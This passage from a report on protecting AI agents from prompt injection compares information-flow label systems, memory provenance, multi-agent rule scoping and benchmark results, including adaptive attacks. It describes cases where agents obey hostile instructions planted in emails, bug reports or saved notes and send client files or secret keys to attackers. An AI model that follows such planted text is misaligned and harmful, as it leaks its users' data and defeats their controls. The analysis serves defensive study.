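| Call 1: read the file | The context stays trusted, and only the lawyer and the client may read what comes from it | The same |
| Call 2: read the inbox | The stranger's email goes into a variable, and a quarantined model looks for news of the case | The client's email goes into a variable, and a quarantined model extracts the address |
| Call 3: send the file | The main model has not seen the instruction. If it opened the email and obeyed, both policies would fail | Allowed if the address is the client's known one. A new address fails both policies |

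The reader list records that the client may see the file, which the label "secret" did not. An impostor who sends a different address does not receive the file.

FIDES guarantees that secret data won't pass directly into a forbidden tool call, but an observer may still learn something from which calls the agent makes. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive because it would essentially ban publicly visible calls after the agent had read anything secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a formal model of agents that covers this kind of leak, and warns that a guarantee that doesn't cover it is weakest where an attacker can easily make the agent's choices depend on the data.

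### FIDES with and without its policy checks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, which had 97 user tasks and 36 attacks in four settings: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. They compared it with a basic agent and with an agent that can pass hidden variables around but never open them. The completion rates below were measured without attacks and are unweighted averages over the four settings. The attack counts leave out cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored.

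| Agent | Attacks that succeeded, checks off | Checks on | Tasks completed, checks off | Checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 0 | 84% | 42% |
| Variables that stay closed | 0 | 0 | 47% | 46% |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 61% | 50% |

The policy checks stopped every attack even for the basic agent. Under those checks, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more of the work on average than the basic agent did. Without the checks, FIDES let 21 attacks through, because nothing prevented the model from opening a hostile variable and then continuing.

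The zeros are less impressive than they look because the researchers marked a type of field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so they knew where the attacks would come from, which a law firm wouldn't. They also left restricted answers out of the test because few of the tasks needed them, so the results don't show how well yes-or-no answers work in practice.

The average completion rate fell from 84 percent for an unprotected agent to 50 percent for FIDES with its checks. Part of the drop came from GPT-4o confusing variable names and making unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, FIDES's completion rate in the travel setting rose from 41 to 68 percent.

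Better models won't remove the rest of the loss. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the trusted-action policy forbids. Hidden data can also make a decision worse without blocking it. One task asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged the transactions by their amounts, without opening the hidden descriptions, and changed the password. The benchmark counted this as a success.

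### PRUDENTIA and the number of human interventions

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons like this one are unfair to labels. They report that earlier deterministic defences, which enforce fixed rules instead of relying on a model's judgement, reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 percent. (The GPT-4o results for FIDES show a larger drop.) But an unprotected agent in real use often asks a person before it does anything important, and the benchmark doesn't count those requests against the agent.

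They propose two measures that do. Let v(τ) be the number of calls in a run τ that need a person's approval because the agent can't establish that they comply with policy. An agent without labels needs approval for every consequential call. Human-in-the-loop load, or HITL load, is the total over all the tasks the agent completes:

HITL load = Σ v(τᵢ), summed over completed tasks.

TCR@k is the task completion rate with at most k interventions per task:

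TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / (number of tasks).

TCR@0 counts only the tasks an agent finishes without help, while TCR@∞ is the ordinary completion rate. Earlier studies had compared the TCR@0 of protected agents with the TCR@∞ of unprotected ones.

PRUDENTIA is a version of FIDES designed to need fewer interventions. It gives its model the policies and the context's current label, and the model must give a justification before it opens a hidden variable. The user can also endorse the content at the model's request, which changes the label from untrusted to trusted.

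Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless email that is labelled untrusted and contains a ten-item to-do list, where each item requires a consequential call.

| | The agent opens the email without endorsement | The user endorses the email first |
|---|---|---|
| Context afterwards | Untrusted | Trusted |
| Interventions | 10, one for each call | 1 |
| Smallest k at which TCR@k counts the task | 10 | 1 |

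If the user wanted only a summary of the email, no consequential call would follow, so endorsement would be an unnecessary intervention. PRUDENTIA therefore lets the model choose between the two options.

The single endorsement is harder for the user than any one of the ten approvals, because the user has to judge the whole email before seeing what the agent will do with it. If an attacker had slipped in the seventh item, a prompt for the seventh call would at least show the payment or the address, but the endorsement would approve it along with the other nine. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people catch every attack. That is optimistic for either kind of prompt, since Anthropic's testers refused so few dangerous commands, though one careful decision may still be safer than ten routine ones.

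On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, both measures improved at each stage:

| Agent | HITL load | TCR@0 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, with approval for every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic, with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | about 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA had a load of 19.2, roughly half of FIDES's 36.8, and completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2 percent compared with 75.7 percent. The difference in completed tasks is too small to explain much of the reduction in load, though an agent could lower its load by failing the tasks that need the most help.

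Kolluri and colleagues also tested web browsing on the benchmark WASP. Attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the model and the website, but never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no interventions and usually completed more tasks. However, the tasks were only to comment on or upvote a post, which an agent can do without reading untrusted text. The test shows that labels can protect an agent on such tasks with almost no loss of usefulness, but it doesn't cover work that depends on what a stranger wrote.

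### One label for the whole session

FIDES can label separate fields, but once the model has read them, the context has a single label. Microsoft has released FIDES as an experimental part of its toolkit for building agents. Its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) shows the advantages and drawbacks of that single label. In one example, an agent sorts bug reports, and one public report contains a hidden instruction to read the project's secret keys and post them as a comment. The agent is allowed to read the keys, but reading them makes its context private, so the system blocks the public comment.

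The drawback is that one untrusted report makes the rest of the run untrusted unless someone explicitly removes it. To avoid this, the release by default hides untrusted text from the main model, which then has to work from summaries. Microsoft is also considering labels for individual messages, and labels that weaken when the system condenses the context. Weakening the labels seems risky, because a condensed version of a hostile report is still derived from that report.

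A firm could also limit label creep by dividing work among several agents. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated tasks of 20 tool calls without a language model. Each simulated agent took on the label of everything it received or passed along. Creep fell when agents could contact one another directly, when there were more of them, and when a few agents held all the sensitive tools. With four sensitive calls per task, routing everything through a central agent raised the share of calls with a sensitive label by about 5 percentage points compared with the ideal arrangement.

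No arrangement eliminated label creep, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need a safe way to lower labels. Their measure probably overstates the damage, because it counts every call made under a sensitive label as a loss, including many that a real policy would allow. Their conclusion still holds, because joins alone never relax a label.

### Tracing which source shaped an output

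The alternative is to label each output according to only the sources that influenced it. Costa and colleagues describe a method that estimates which messages influenced an answer, then generates the answer again from those messages alone. The new answer can't contain anything from the omitted messages, although the choice of which to omit might reveal a little about them.

Other methods look inside the model. *GIF* (2026) measures how much small changes to a passage would alter the output. Xu and colleagues show that this signal shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the word it produces. If that probability is 99.9 percent, the signal almost disappears, even if one email determined the answer. Deleting a passage to see whether the output changes also fails when the same information appears elsewhere.

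Their own tool, Sightline, uses attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text when it produces each new word. They proved that in a standard language model, a small change to one passage can affect later text only through attention. However, a model may attend to a passage without using it, and a passage it barely attends to may still determine the output. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use. It then sets its threshold for counting a passage as used so that, on average, it misses no more than a chosen share of true influences.

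With that share set at 1 percent, Sightline removed 44 to 66 percent of the unnecessary labels in programs it had not seen in training. Xu and colleagues also applied it to 120 steps of an AgentDojo agent under attack, with a 5 percent limit. Sightline removed half of the label creep, and an integrity policy using its labels blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack.

That is promising, but 34 calls are too few to show that attacks rarely get through. If the method missed 8 percent of such calls in the long run, it would still catch all 34 about 6 percent of the time. The promised miss rate also applies only to calls that resemble the ones used to set the threshold. An attacker can write text that resembles none of them, and Xu and colleagues prove that faint attention can hide a real influence.

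### NeuroTaint's comparison with FIDES

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's log after a run for influence that simple text matching would miss. It first checks whether content from an untrusted source reappears in a sensitive call, even in other words. If it finds nothing, it checks whether the source affected the decision to make the call, by replacing the source with neutral text and asking a language model whether the agent would still have made it.

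In one scenario, a poisoned search result tells an agent to submit its findings to an outside address before running any code. The agent then calls a tool that sends data out instead of the one that runs code. It sends its own research, so the main content of the message copies nothing from the search result. (The address does come from the search result, so this example is easier to catch than an instruction that only changes which tool the agent picks.)

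Cai and colleagues built 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, an untrusted source really did influence a sensitive call.

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Real influences found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Influences on the decision alone found, out of 40 | 37 | 17 |

By this measure, FIDES did no better than chance. But FIDES is meant to stop a forbidden call before it happens, and the comparison used it as a detector that looks for a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool. Once the model has read an email, its later calls have the email's label, whether or not they copy any words, so FIDES never has to determine whether the email affected the model's decision. The 23 decisions that FIDES "missed" therefore don't show that the real system would have allowed those calls.

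The baseline may also have been set up poorly. In four of the frameworks it flagged none of the 80 scenarios, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. Some other misses reflect a limit of the method, such as when influence passes through stored memory into a later session but the label isn't stored with it.

The 106 false alarms are better evidence against coarse labels. They show how often an untrusted source and a sensitive call occur in the same run without one affecting the other. A strict policy would block many such calls or send them to a person.

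NeuroTaint could not replace FIDES, because it works only after the harm has occurred. An investigator can accept its 13 misses out of 200. But if it controlled access with the same miss rate, and its misses were independent, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have about a 74 percent chance of getting at least one through. Cai and colleagues describe the two approaches as complementary.

### Who assigns the first labels

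Joins and tracing only spread labels that someone has already assigned. In Microsoft's release, developers label each data source, and a tool that nobody has labelled counts as trusted and public. If the law firm forgot to label its inbox tool, a stranger's email would be treated as trusted text that anyone may read. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted and private would be safer but would interrupt more work. Microsoft has asked developers whether they would accept an untrusted default.

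Some labels can come from existing records. Costa and colleagues suggest treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, and note that mail servers can verify a sender's address. But a verified address proves only who sent the message, and an honest sender can forward text written by a stranger.

The defence in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* bases labels on who owns a record, so the agent doesn't have to judge what is sensitive. With this defence, the agent completed 72.4 percent of ordinary tasks, close to the 75.9 percent achieved with the best alternative tested. This suggests that labels can have little effect on task completion when ownership is clear. The tests covered requests for personal information, which is a narrower job than running an office.

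Each of a law firm's files belongs to a client's case, so its ownership is clear, but trust is harder to assign. Marking a whole file as trusted, as in the law-firm example, would let an instruction in an opposing lawyer's letter reach the assistant unchecked, so the firm would need to label each document separately.

### Who may relax a label

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other organisations, argues that the model should be treated as untrusted. Users, administrators or developers should set the policy, and nothing the agent reads should be able to expand what it allows. By this standard, an agent may request an exception to the policy but must not approve one.

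PRUDENTIA follows this principle for endorsement, since the model can request it but only the user can give it. Kolluri and colleagues left out declassification because whether private data may leave depends on the recipient and the occasion. PRUDENTIA instead asks the user about each call, without permanently lowering the data's label. This suits the law firm, where relabelling a file as public so that the client can receive it would also allow it to be sent to anyone else.

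*Agent libOS* (2026) describes an even narrower exception that lets one agent send one exact piece of content to one destination, once. The lawyer's approval in the honest trace could take this form. *ActPlane* (2026) tracks labels in the operating system. It likewise never removes a label as data spreads, and leaves removal to a separate hierarchy of authority.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

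The most useful evidence about tracing would come from attackers who know exactly how the tracing tool works and write text to evade it. Measuring a low miss rate would take thousands of attempts. AgentDojo is becoming less useful for this. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that two protected agent designs, CaMeL and its own ELBA, resisted all 105 of the benchmark's Slack attacks with every model tested. They did so even with policy checks off, so the test can't show whether the labels would have stopped anything.

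The open question for single-label systems is how much they obstruct real work. An office trial could record how many harmless calls the system blocked, how many approvals each person gave per day, and how often people endorsed planted attacks. The people who assign the labels should not know where the attacks will appear, unlike Costa and colleagues, who did.

Until someone runs such tests, a firm has good reason to use the join for payments, deletions and outgoing client data, where missing a single influence could do lasting harm. Tracing is already good enough to help investigators and to show a lawyer which email probably prompted a request for approval.

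## Whether a rule should bind the session, the user or the whole team of agents

A rule against combining access rights has to track the accesses of some subject, and it fails if the combination is spread over several subjects that it tracks separately. For example, even a perfect label on an agent's context has no effect in the next session unless someone stores the label with the text.

Brewer and Nash met this problem when they fitted the Chinese Wall to Clark and Wilson's model, which controls what programs a user may run on which data. That model suggests treating each pair of a user and a running program as a separate subject. An analyst could then read Oil Company A's files through one program and Oil Company B's through another without either subject breaking the rule. Brewer and Nash therefore insisted that the subject is the user, meaning the human being who causes the transaction.

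A history-based rule shows the difference. If it binds each session, it compares the forbidden set F only with that session's own past accesses, H(s), and the new request r. If it binds a user with sessions s₁ to sₙ, it refuses r when

F ⊆ H(s₁) ∪ … ∪ H(sₙ) ∪ {r}.

Most of the rules proposed for AI agents bind the session, and so depend on nothing connecting it to earlier ones.

### Android apps that pooled their permissions

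Kirin checked each Android app separately, so two apps could get around it by working together. Schlegel, Zhang and colleagues (2011) showed this in *Soundcomber* with an experimental app that posed as a voice recorder or dialler, which gave it a plausible reason to request the microphone. It didn't request internet access. When the user telephoned a credit card company, the app recorded the call and extracted the card number on the phone itself. A second app with internet access, either one written for the purpose or the phone's ordinary browser, could then send the number out.

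Kirin's rule 2 forbids a single app from holding the phone-state, audio-recording and internet permissions together. Soundcomber needed only the first two and its companion app needed only the third, so both would have passed.

Schlegel and colleagues protected the conversation instead of restricting the apps. Their reference monitor blanked the recording whenever the user called a number on a protected list. This defence works no matter how many apps take part, but it suits only data that is sensitive at certain moments. Location is always sensitive, so the same approach would block every app that uses it.

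In *Analysis of the Communication between Colluding Applications on Modern Smartphones* (2012), Marforio, Ritzdorf and colleagues traced the problem to the assumption that a phone can restrict apps one by one and then safely run them together. They measured how fast apps could pass data through covert channels. One of the slower channels took about 20 seconds to send a location and about five minutes to send a few contacts, while the fastest sent either in less than a second. Such attacks seemed theoretical until Blasco, Chen and colleagues found colluding code in several real apps, which they reported in *Wild Android Collusions* (2016).

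Bugiel, Davi and colleagues (2011), in *XManDroid*, proposed a monitor that judges linked apps together, and they extended it a year later in *Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android*. The monitor keeps a graph of apps, files, system services and network connections, and adds a line whenever two of them communicate. Let P(a) be the permissions of app a and Z a forbidden set. If neither a nor b holds all of Z, the monitor still refuses a link between them when

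Z ⊆ P(a) ∪ P(b).

The monitor also marks each entry in a shared database, such as the contacts list, with the apps that wrote it. When another app reads the database, the monitor leaves out any entry whose writer and reader would together hold a forbidden set.

An installer could not apply this test in advance, because almost any two apps could communicate in principle, so it would have to reject nearly every app. The monitor avoids this problem by counting only the links that apps actually make.

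Bugiel and colleagues had 25 students use 50 popular apps, and wrote their own apps to carry out published attacks. The monitor caught all the attacks, including every version of Soundcomber's, and raised no false alarms. The researchers had expected such general rules to block some harmless communication as well. That probably didn't happen because the popular apps rarely communicated directly with each other and none of them shared files.

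Marforio and colleagues then tested the monitor against their own channels. It missed three of the ten covert channels, two of them outside its intended scope, and one of the six open ones. They also warned that it would stop two benign apps from sharing harmless data, because it checks the apps' permissions and not what they send. On a phone, a false alarm can crash an app if its developer assumed the system would allow the connection.

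The lack of false alarms probably wouldn't carry over to AI agents, because they exchange notes, files and tasks in their normal work. If a monitor pooled the rights of every pair of connected sessions, it would soon treat an office's sessions as one subject with every right.

### How agent sessions become connected

Saved memory is the most direct link between sessions, because many agents store facts during one session and search them in later ones. An attacker doesn't need access to the store, because the agent itself may save hostile text while summarising a document. Shared files also link sessions, but other people and programs can change them too.

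A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts for part of a task, usually with its own context window. When the sub-agent returns a summary, the parent's access history doesn't show what the sub-agent read. To keep a session rule accurate, the harness has to give the sub-agent its parent's label along with the instructions, and join the sub-agent's label to the parent's when the summary comes back.

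Messages between separate agents need the same treatment, but they may cross from one company's system to another. Wei and Xiong point out that neither MCP nor A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, has built-in fields for such labels. They recommend that the receiver treat an unlabelled message as carrying the join of every label the message may have picked up. This is safe, but it would probably make most messages from other companies' agents useless for sensitive work.

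A harness can label only the links it knows about, so agents that find another way to communicate can escape a session rule.

### A note that outlives its session

Suppose the law firm divides its assistant's work between sessions. Monday's session can read the inbox and save notes, but it can't open client files or send email. It reads the stranger's email, which claims that the client has a new address for documents, and saves the address as a note. Tuesday's session can read client files and notes and send email, but it can't open the inbox. When the lawyer asks it to send the client a copy of the file, it finds the note and sends the file to the stranger's address.

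A note can also leak secrets. One session reads a client's file and saves a summary as a note. A later session has no access to client files, but it reads the summary and then a hostile web page containing instructions to email the summary to an attacker.

| Rule, applied to each session | False address in a note | Client's secrets in a note |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on holding client files, inbox and email together | Missed | Missed |
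| Agents Rule of Two, with notes counted as trusted and not private | Missed | Missed |
| Chinese Wall write rule for email | Stopped, because the address isn't the client's | Missed |
| FIDES, with either policy enough to allow an email and no labels on notes | Missed | Missed |

The write rule stops the first theft, wherever the address came from, because the file and the email are in the same session. It doesn't stop the second because the harness has recorded the later session as having read only a note.

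FIDES fails here only because the notes have lost their labels, and Microsoft's release treats unlabelled sources as trusted and public. It therefore treats the false address as a trusted choice of recipient and the summary as text that anyone may read.

The firm could make the Rule of Two catch both thefts by treating all notes as both untrusted and private. But every session that used the notes would then have two of the three properties, so it would need supervision whenever it sent an email or changed anything. Binding the rule to the lawyer would also catch both thefts, provided the same lawyer ran all the sessions. But within a day or two, any lawyer's sessions will together have read both client files and strangers' email, and the rule would then stop the lawyer from sending anything.

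### Keeping trust labels on saved memory

MemLineage, which Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, presented in May, instead stores a trust label with each note. It works in these steps:

1. When the agent saves an entry, the system records who wrote it and which earlier entries or outside documents were in the context. These are the entry's parents. A digital signature covers the whole record, so nobody can change the label later without detection.
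2. The system gives each parent a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the new entry. In the simplest setting, every parent gets a weight of 1.
3. The entry takes the worst trust level among its parents whose weight exceeds a threshold τ. Levels run from 0 for trusted text to 3 for text from outside.
4. When a later session retrieves the entry, the system checks the signature and attaches the trust level to the text.
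5. Before a sensitive tool call, a gate checks whether any important argument rests on untrusted memory. It can refuse the call, ask the user, or replace the argument with a value from a trusted source.

If w(p, c) is the influence of parent p on entry c, then step 3 is

level(c) = max level(p), taken over parents with w(p, c) > τ.

When every weight is 1, this is the join that FIDES applies within a session, except that it persists across sessions. Lower weights let the system ignore weak influences, with the same risk of missing a real one.

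Ouyang and Hou prove that an entry can't become trusted if every step between it and an untrusted source has a weight above τ, however many sessions lie between them. A signature without this record of parents would not help the law firm, because the assistant wrote Monday's note and the signature would therefore be valid.

MemLineage would record the stranger's email as a parent of Monday's note and treat the note as outside text. In Tuesday's session, the agent could still read the note and mention it to the lawyer, but the gate wouldn't let it use the address. If the firm's records contained the client's real address, the gate could substitute that and allow the lawyer's request to go through.

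One of Ouyang and Hou's tests closely resembles this case. In the first session, the agent summarises an outside vendor's document into memory. In the second, it retrieves only the summary before proposing an email. The email went out with no defence and with signature checks alone, but MemLineage blocked it. The agent's behaviour was scripted, so the test confirms that the mechanism works as designed but can't measure how often a real model would follow the attack.

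They also ran the same task with live models. Without a defence, gpt-5.3-codex sent the email in 25 percent of 20 trials and gpt-5.4-mini in 20 percent of 10. Neither sent it with MemLineage on, and gpt-5.2 never sent it with or without MemLineage. Because the samples are small, the true rate for gpt-5.3-codex with MemLineage could be as high as 16 percent.

A harder test of MemLineage used six AgentDojo banking cases, with the agent set to trust whatever its tools returned. All six attacks succeeded without MemLineage, and none succeeded with it. The unprotected agent completed two of the six original tasks, while the protected agent completed four when the gate could replace an attacker's values with trusted ones. But the benchmark specified which bill the gate should trust, and a firm would have to maintain that information itself.

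There is less evidence on false alarms. MemLineage allowed all four scripted harmless workflows, whereas a defence that withheld all saved memory blocked all four. Ouyang and Hou also built 13 cases in which the context of a sensitive action contained both trusted and untrusted text. A rule that treated the whole context as untrusted allowed none of the intended actions. Checking each of the action's arguments separately allowed nine and still blocked all 13 of the attacker's values.

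The default settings have a serious weakness, because an entry counts as trusted if no parent exceeds the threshold. An agent that saves hostile text without a recorded source therefore gives it a clean label. Labels can also fade over a chain of summaries. Suppose a model that judges influence gives the first step a weight of 0.9, and each later step 70 percent of the one before. The fifth step then has a weight of

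0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22.

With a threshold of 0.3, the untrusted label disappears at that step. Giving every parent a weight of 1 prevents the fading. Refusing sensitive actions that rely on entries with no recorded parents closes the other gap, but in the scripted tests it also blocked a legitimate instruction that the user had saved directly.

MemLineage tracks trust but not secrecy, so it wouldn't by itself prevent the second theft, in which a client's secrets leave through a note. The firm would also need to store with each note either a list of permitted readers or the reading history that Fehis and colleagues attach to files.

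### Limits that a team of agents shares

Sub-agents create a different problem, because a team can exceed a limit that each member obeys. Wei and Xiong start from a rule that delegation may only narrow authority. If R(task) is the set of rights granted for the whole task, and the agents working on it have rights R(a₁) to R(aₙ), then

R(a₁) ∪ … ∪ R(aₙ) ⊆ R(task).

A firm can therefore check a static rule once, against the rights granted for the task. If those rights don't include a forbidden set, no team of sub-agents can assemble one by pooling the rights they received. This holds only if every service the agents use checks the narrowed rights and the agents have no other source of authority. Wei and Xiong cite a system that verifies each step of delegation in only about 0.22 milliseconds.

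Narrowing doesn't limit totals, however. Suppose a lawyer lets the assistant buy one flight for an expert witness, and the assistant asks two sub-agents to find and book it. If each may buy one ticket, they can buy two without either exceeding its limit. Wei and Xiong's solution is a shared ledger. Each agent must reserve its purchase before it buys anything, and for a task with budget B the ledger maintains

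reserved + spent ≤ B.

The ledger has to check the budget and make the reservation in a single step. Otherwise, both sub-agents could see that one ticket remained and try to buy it. Each purchase also carries an identifier that stays the same if the agent retries after a timeout, so the service can recognise the second request as a repeat.

A limit on each task does not limit the total across tasks. An attacker who can split a goal into n tasks, each with its own budget B, can use a total of nB. Wei and Xiong therefore add a budget for the user that carries over from one task to the next. A per-task limit on disclosure has the same weakness, since 50 tasks that may each send out one page of a client's file can together send out 50 pages.

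Wei and Xiong proved these results about a model and have not measured a deployed system. The ledger would also add a point of failure, because agents would have to stop spending whenever they couldn't reach it.

### What each choice catches and costs

| The rule binds | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The session | Combinations within one context | Combinations spread over notes, files or sub-agents | Low, since a new session starts clean |
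| The user | Combinations across all of one person's sessions | Leaks between people through shared files or messages | Restrictions never expire |
| The task | Pooled rights and shared totals within a team | Notes that pass from one task to the next | Someone must define each task and run a shared ledger |
| The data store | Labelled notes and files, whoever reads them | Totals, and links outside the store | Every program that writes to the store must record its sources |

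For the law firm, conflict-of-interest rules must bind the lawyer, because the lawyer remembers what every session reported. As under the original Chinese Wall, the firm then needs different lawyers for clients whose interests conflict.

The risk of injected instructions is a poor reason to apply a rule to all of the lawyer's sessions, because hostile text can affect a later session only if that session receives the text or something derived from it. Labels on stored data can track that material between sessions without restricting the lawyer's unrelated work. Limits on spending or disclosure should apply to the task, with a further cap for the user.

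These rules can all apply at once. Brewer and Nash allowed an access only if the user could run the program and both the user and the program could read the object. The firm's harness could likewise allow a call only if every applicable rule permits it. Then a lawyer working for Oil Company A could not open Oil Company B's files in any session, but could still start a clean session after reading a suspicious email.

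## Whether injection-resistant models remove the need for such rules

Limits on sessions, users and tasks obstruct some honest work. Firms put up with this largely because a language model may obey text it was only supposed to read. Meta proposed the Agents Rule of Two only as a measure until models can reliably refuse to obey such text, but did not say how reliable they would have to be. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test in which three of its models resisted every attack. Willison (2026) reports that Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic thought the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta".

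### The evaluation that Anthropic commissioned

Anthropic hired an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test coding agents on 72 attack scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. In each scenario, the agent encountered hostile instructions in material it read through its tools or in a web browser. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as stolen data, financial fraud or phishing for passwords. Trajectory Labs ran every scenario ten times, for a total of 720 attempts per model.

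| Agent | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, in auto mode | 0% for each model |
| Anthropic's latest models, with permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with full access | 19.03% |

All the tested models faced attack text optimised against a different, earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection, which left out any safeguards in the two companies' browser extensions. The results don't cover the new version of OpenAI's automatic review, which was released shortly before Anthropic published.

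The attacks seem to have failed mostly because of the Claude models' own resistance, not because of auto mode. If the 0.09 percent is an average over the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Even if auto mode's checks made no difference, both successes would have fallen in the unprotected runs by chance about a quarter of the time. The test is good evidence that the models resist attacks of this kind, but it provides almost no information about how much the checks add. GPT-5.6 Sol had weaker resistance of its own, and automatic review removed more than two thirds of the successful attacks against it.

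### Other evidence for relying on the model

A second benchmark also shows rapid improvement. According to figures in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026), attackers succeeded against Opus 5 0.2 percent of the time with a single attempt and 2.0 percent of the time with 15 attempts, compared with 0.5 and 5.5 percent for the previous version, Opus 4.8. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 16.5 percent of the time against the best model from another company and 43.9 percent of the time against the worst of the GPT-5.6 models, so a firm's choice of model matters a great deal.

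Real attacks also seem to be rare and fairly weak. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched about 143 million issues, code proposals and comments on GitHub for text that a human reader can't see but an agent can. It found 43 attacks, about one per 3.3 million items. An agent that read 1,000 random items a day would meet an attack about every nine years. Nakibly and Babo also replayed the attacks against five models. Only one, a small model, carried out any of them, and it did so in 19 percent of cases.

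That count is a minimum, because the search covered only hidden text. The attacks weren't random either. More than half were aimed at a project's own agents, and about one in five named the real tools or output fields of the agent it targeted, so the attacker must have studied the project first. A law firm with a valuable client can't assume that it will meet attacks at the average rate. (Removing the hidden comments before the small model read them stopped every attack, and that is a fixed rule.)

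Resistant models should also be compared with fixed rules as people actually use them. The testers in Anthropic's approval study let most dangerous commands through, and strict labels can leave many ordinary tasks unfinished. A model that resists nearly every attack might well protect a busy office better than a rule that staff click past or switch off.

### What happened when attackers could adapt

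Earlier defences had looked just as strong until researchers tried harder to break them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the model's limits. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

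The difference was that the original tests mainly used fixed collections of known attacks, or general-purpose search programs with small budgets, while Nasr and colleagues repeatedly tried an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. Their attackers included programs and more than 500 people in a competition.

Two of the defences changed the prompt, by marking the trusted text or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Against these, the success rate was as low as 1 percent for fixed attacks and above 95 percent for adaptive ones. Against a model trained to resist injection, it rose from 2 percent for fixed attacks to 96 percent for adaptive ones. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. It failed 76 percent of the time against attackers who didn't know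 how it worked, and 95 percent of the time against those who did.

This is strong evidence against trusting a low score on a fixed test. It doesn't show that fixed rules on access rights would have stopped the attacks, because none of the 12 defences was such a rule. It also concerns models and defences from 2025, and newer tests have had more mixed results.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. They succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To succeed, an attack also had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's final answer. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so the attackers weren't running out of weaknesses to find. They had an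 advantage over most real attackers because they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

The newest independent result is more favourable to injection-resistant models. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) built a program that rewrites failed attacks, and gave it up to 529 attempts at each of 97 AgentDojo scenarios. It succeeded against Claude Haiku 5.5 in six scenarios, compared with four for the benchmark's fixed attack. Against Qwen3.6-35B, a model with downloadable weights, the fixed attack succeeded in 10 percent of scenarios and the best adaptive attacker in 84 percent.

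Adaptive attacks no longer defeat every defence as thoroughly as they did in 2025. But they still succeeded in six of 97 scenarios, about one in 16, and expert humans might have succeeded in more. When Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with an automated search, the humans succeeded in every scenario and the search in 69 percent.

### What zero successes in 720 attempts supports

Suppose every attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no success in n attempts is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that would make a clean result this lucky only 5 percent of the time:

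(1 − p)⁷²⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0042.

Zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 percent, or one success in 240 attempts. This upper limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of attempts tested.

The attempts weren't fully independent, however, because Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times. If all ten runs of a scenario ended the same way, the test would contain only 72 separate observations, and the bound would rise to about 4.1 percent. Real runs fall somewhere between full independence and identical outcomes. In the benchmark that Schneier discusses, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 percent of the time. Fifteen independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once about 38 percent of the time, but the measured figure was 20 percent, so attacks evidently succeed much more often in some scenarios than in others.

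Even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed, an attacker who makes many attempts can have a high chance of succeeding at least once. Willison argued in September 2025 that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the remaining 1 percent. The table gives the chance of at least one success if attempts are independent. The benchmark suggests that this assumption somewhat overstates the risk.

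| Success rate per attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.4% | 6% | 33% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.15% | 1% | 10% |

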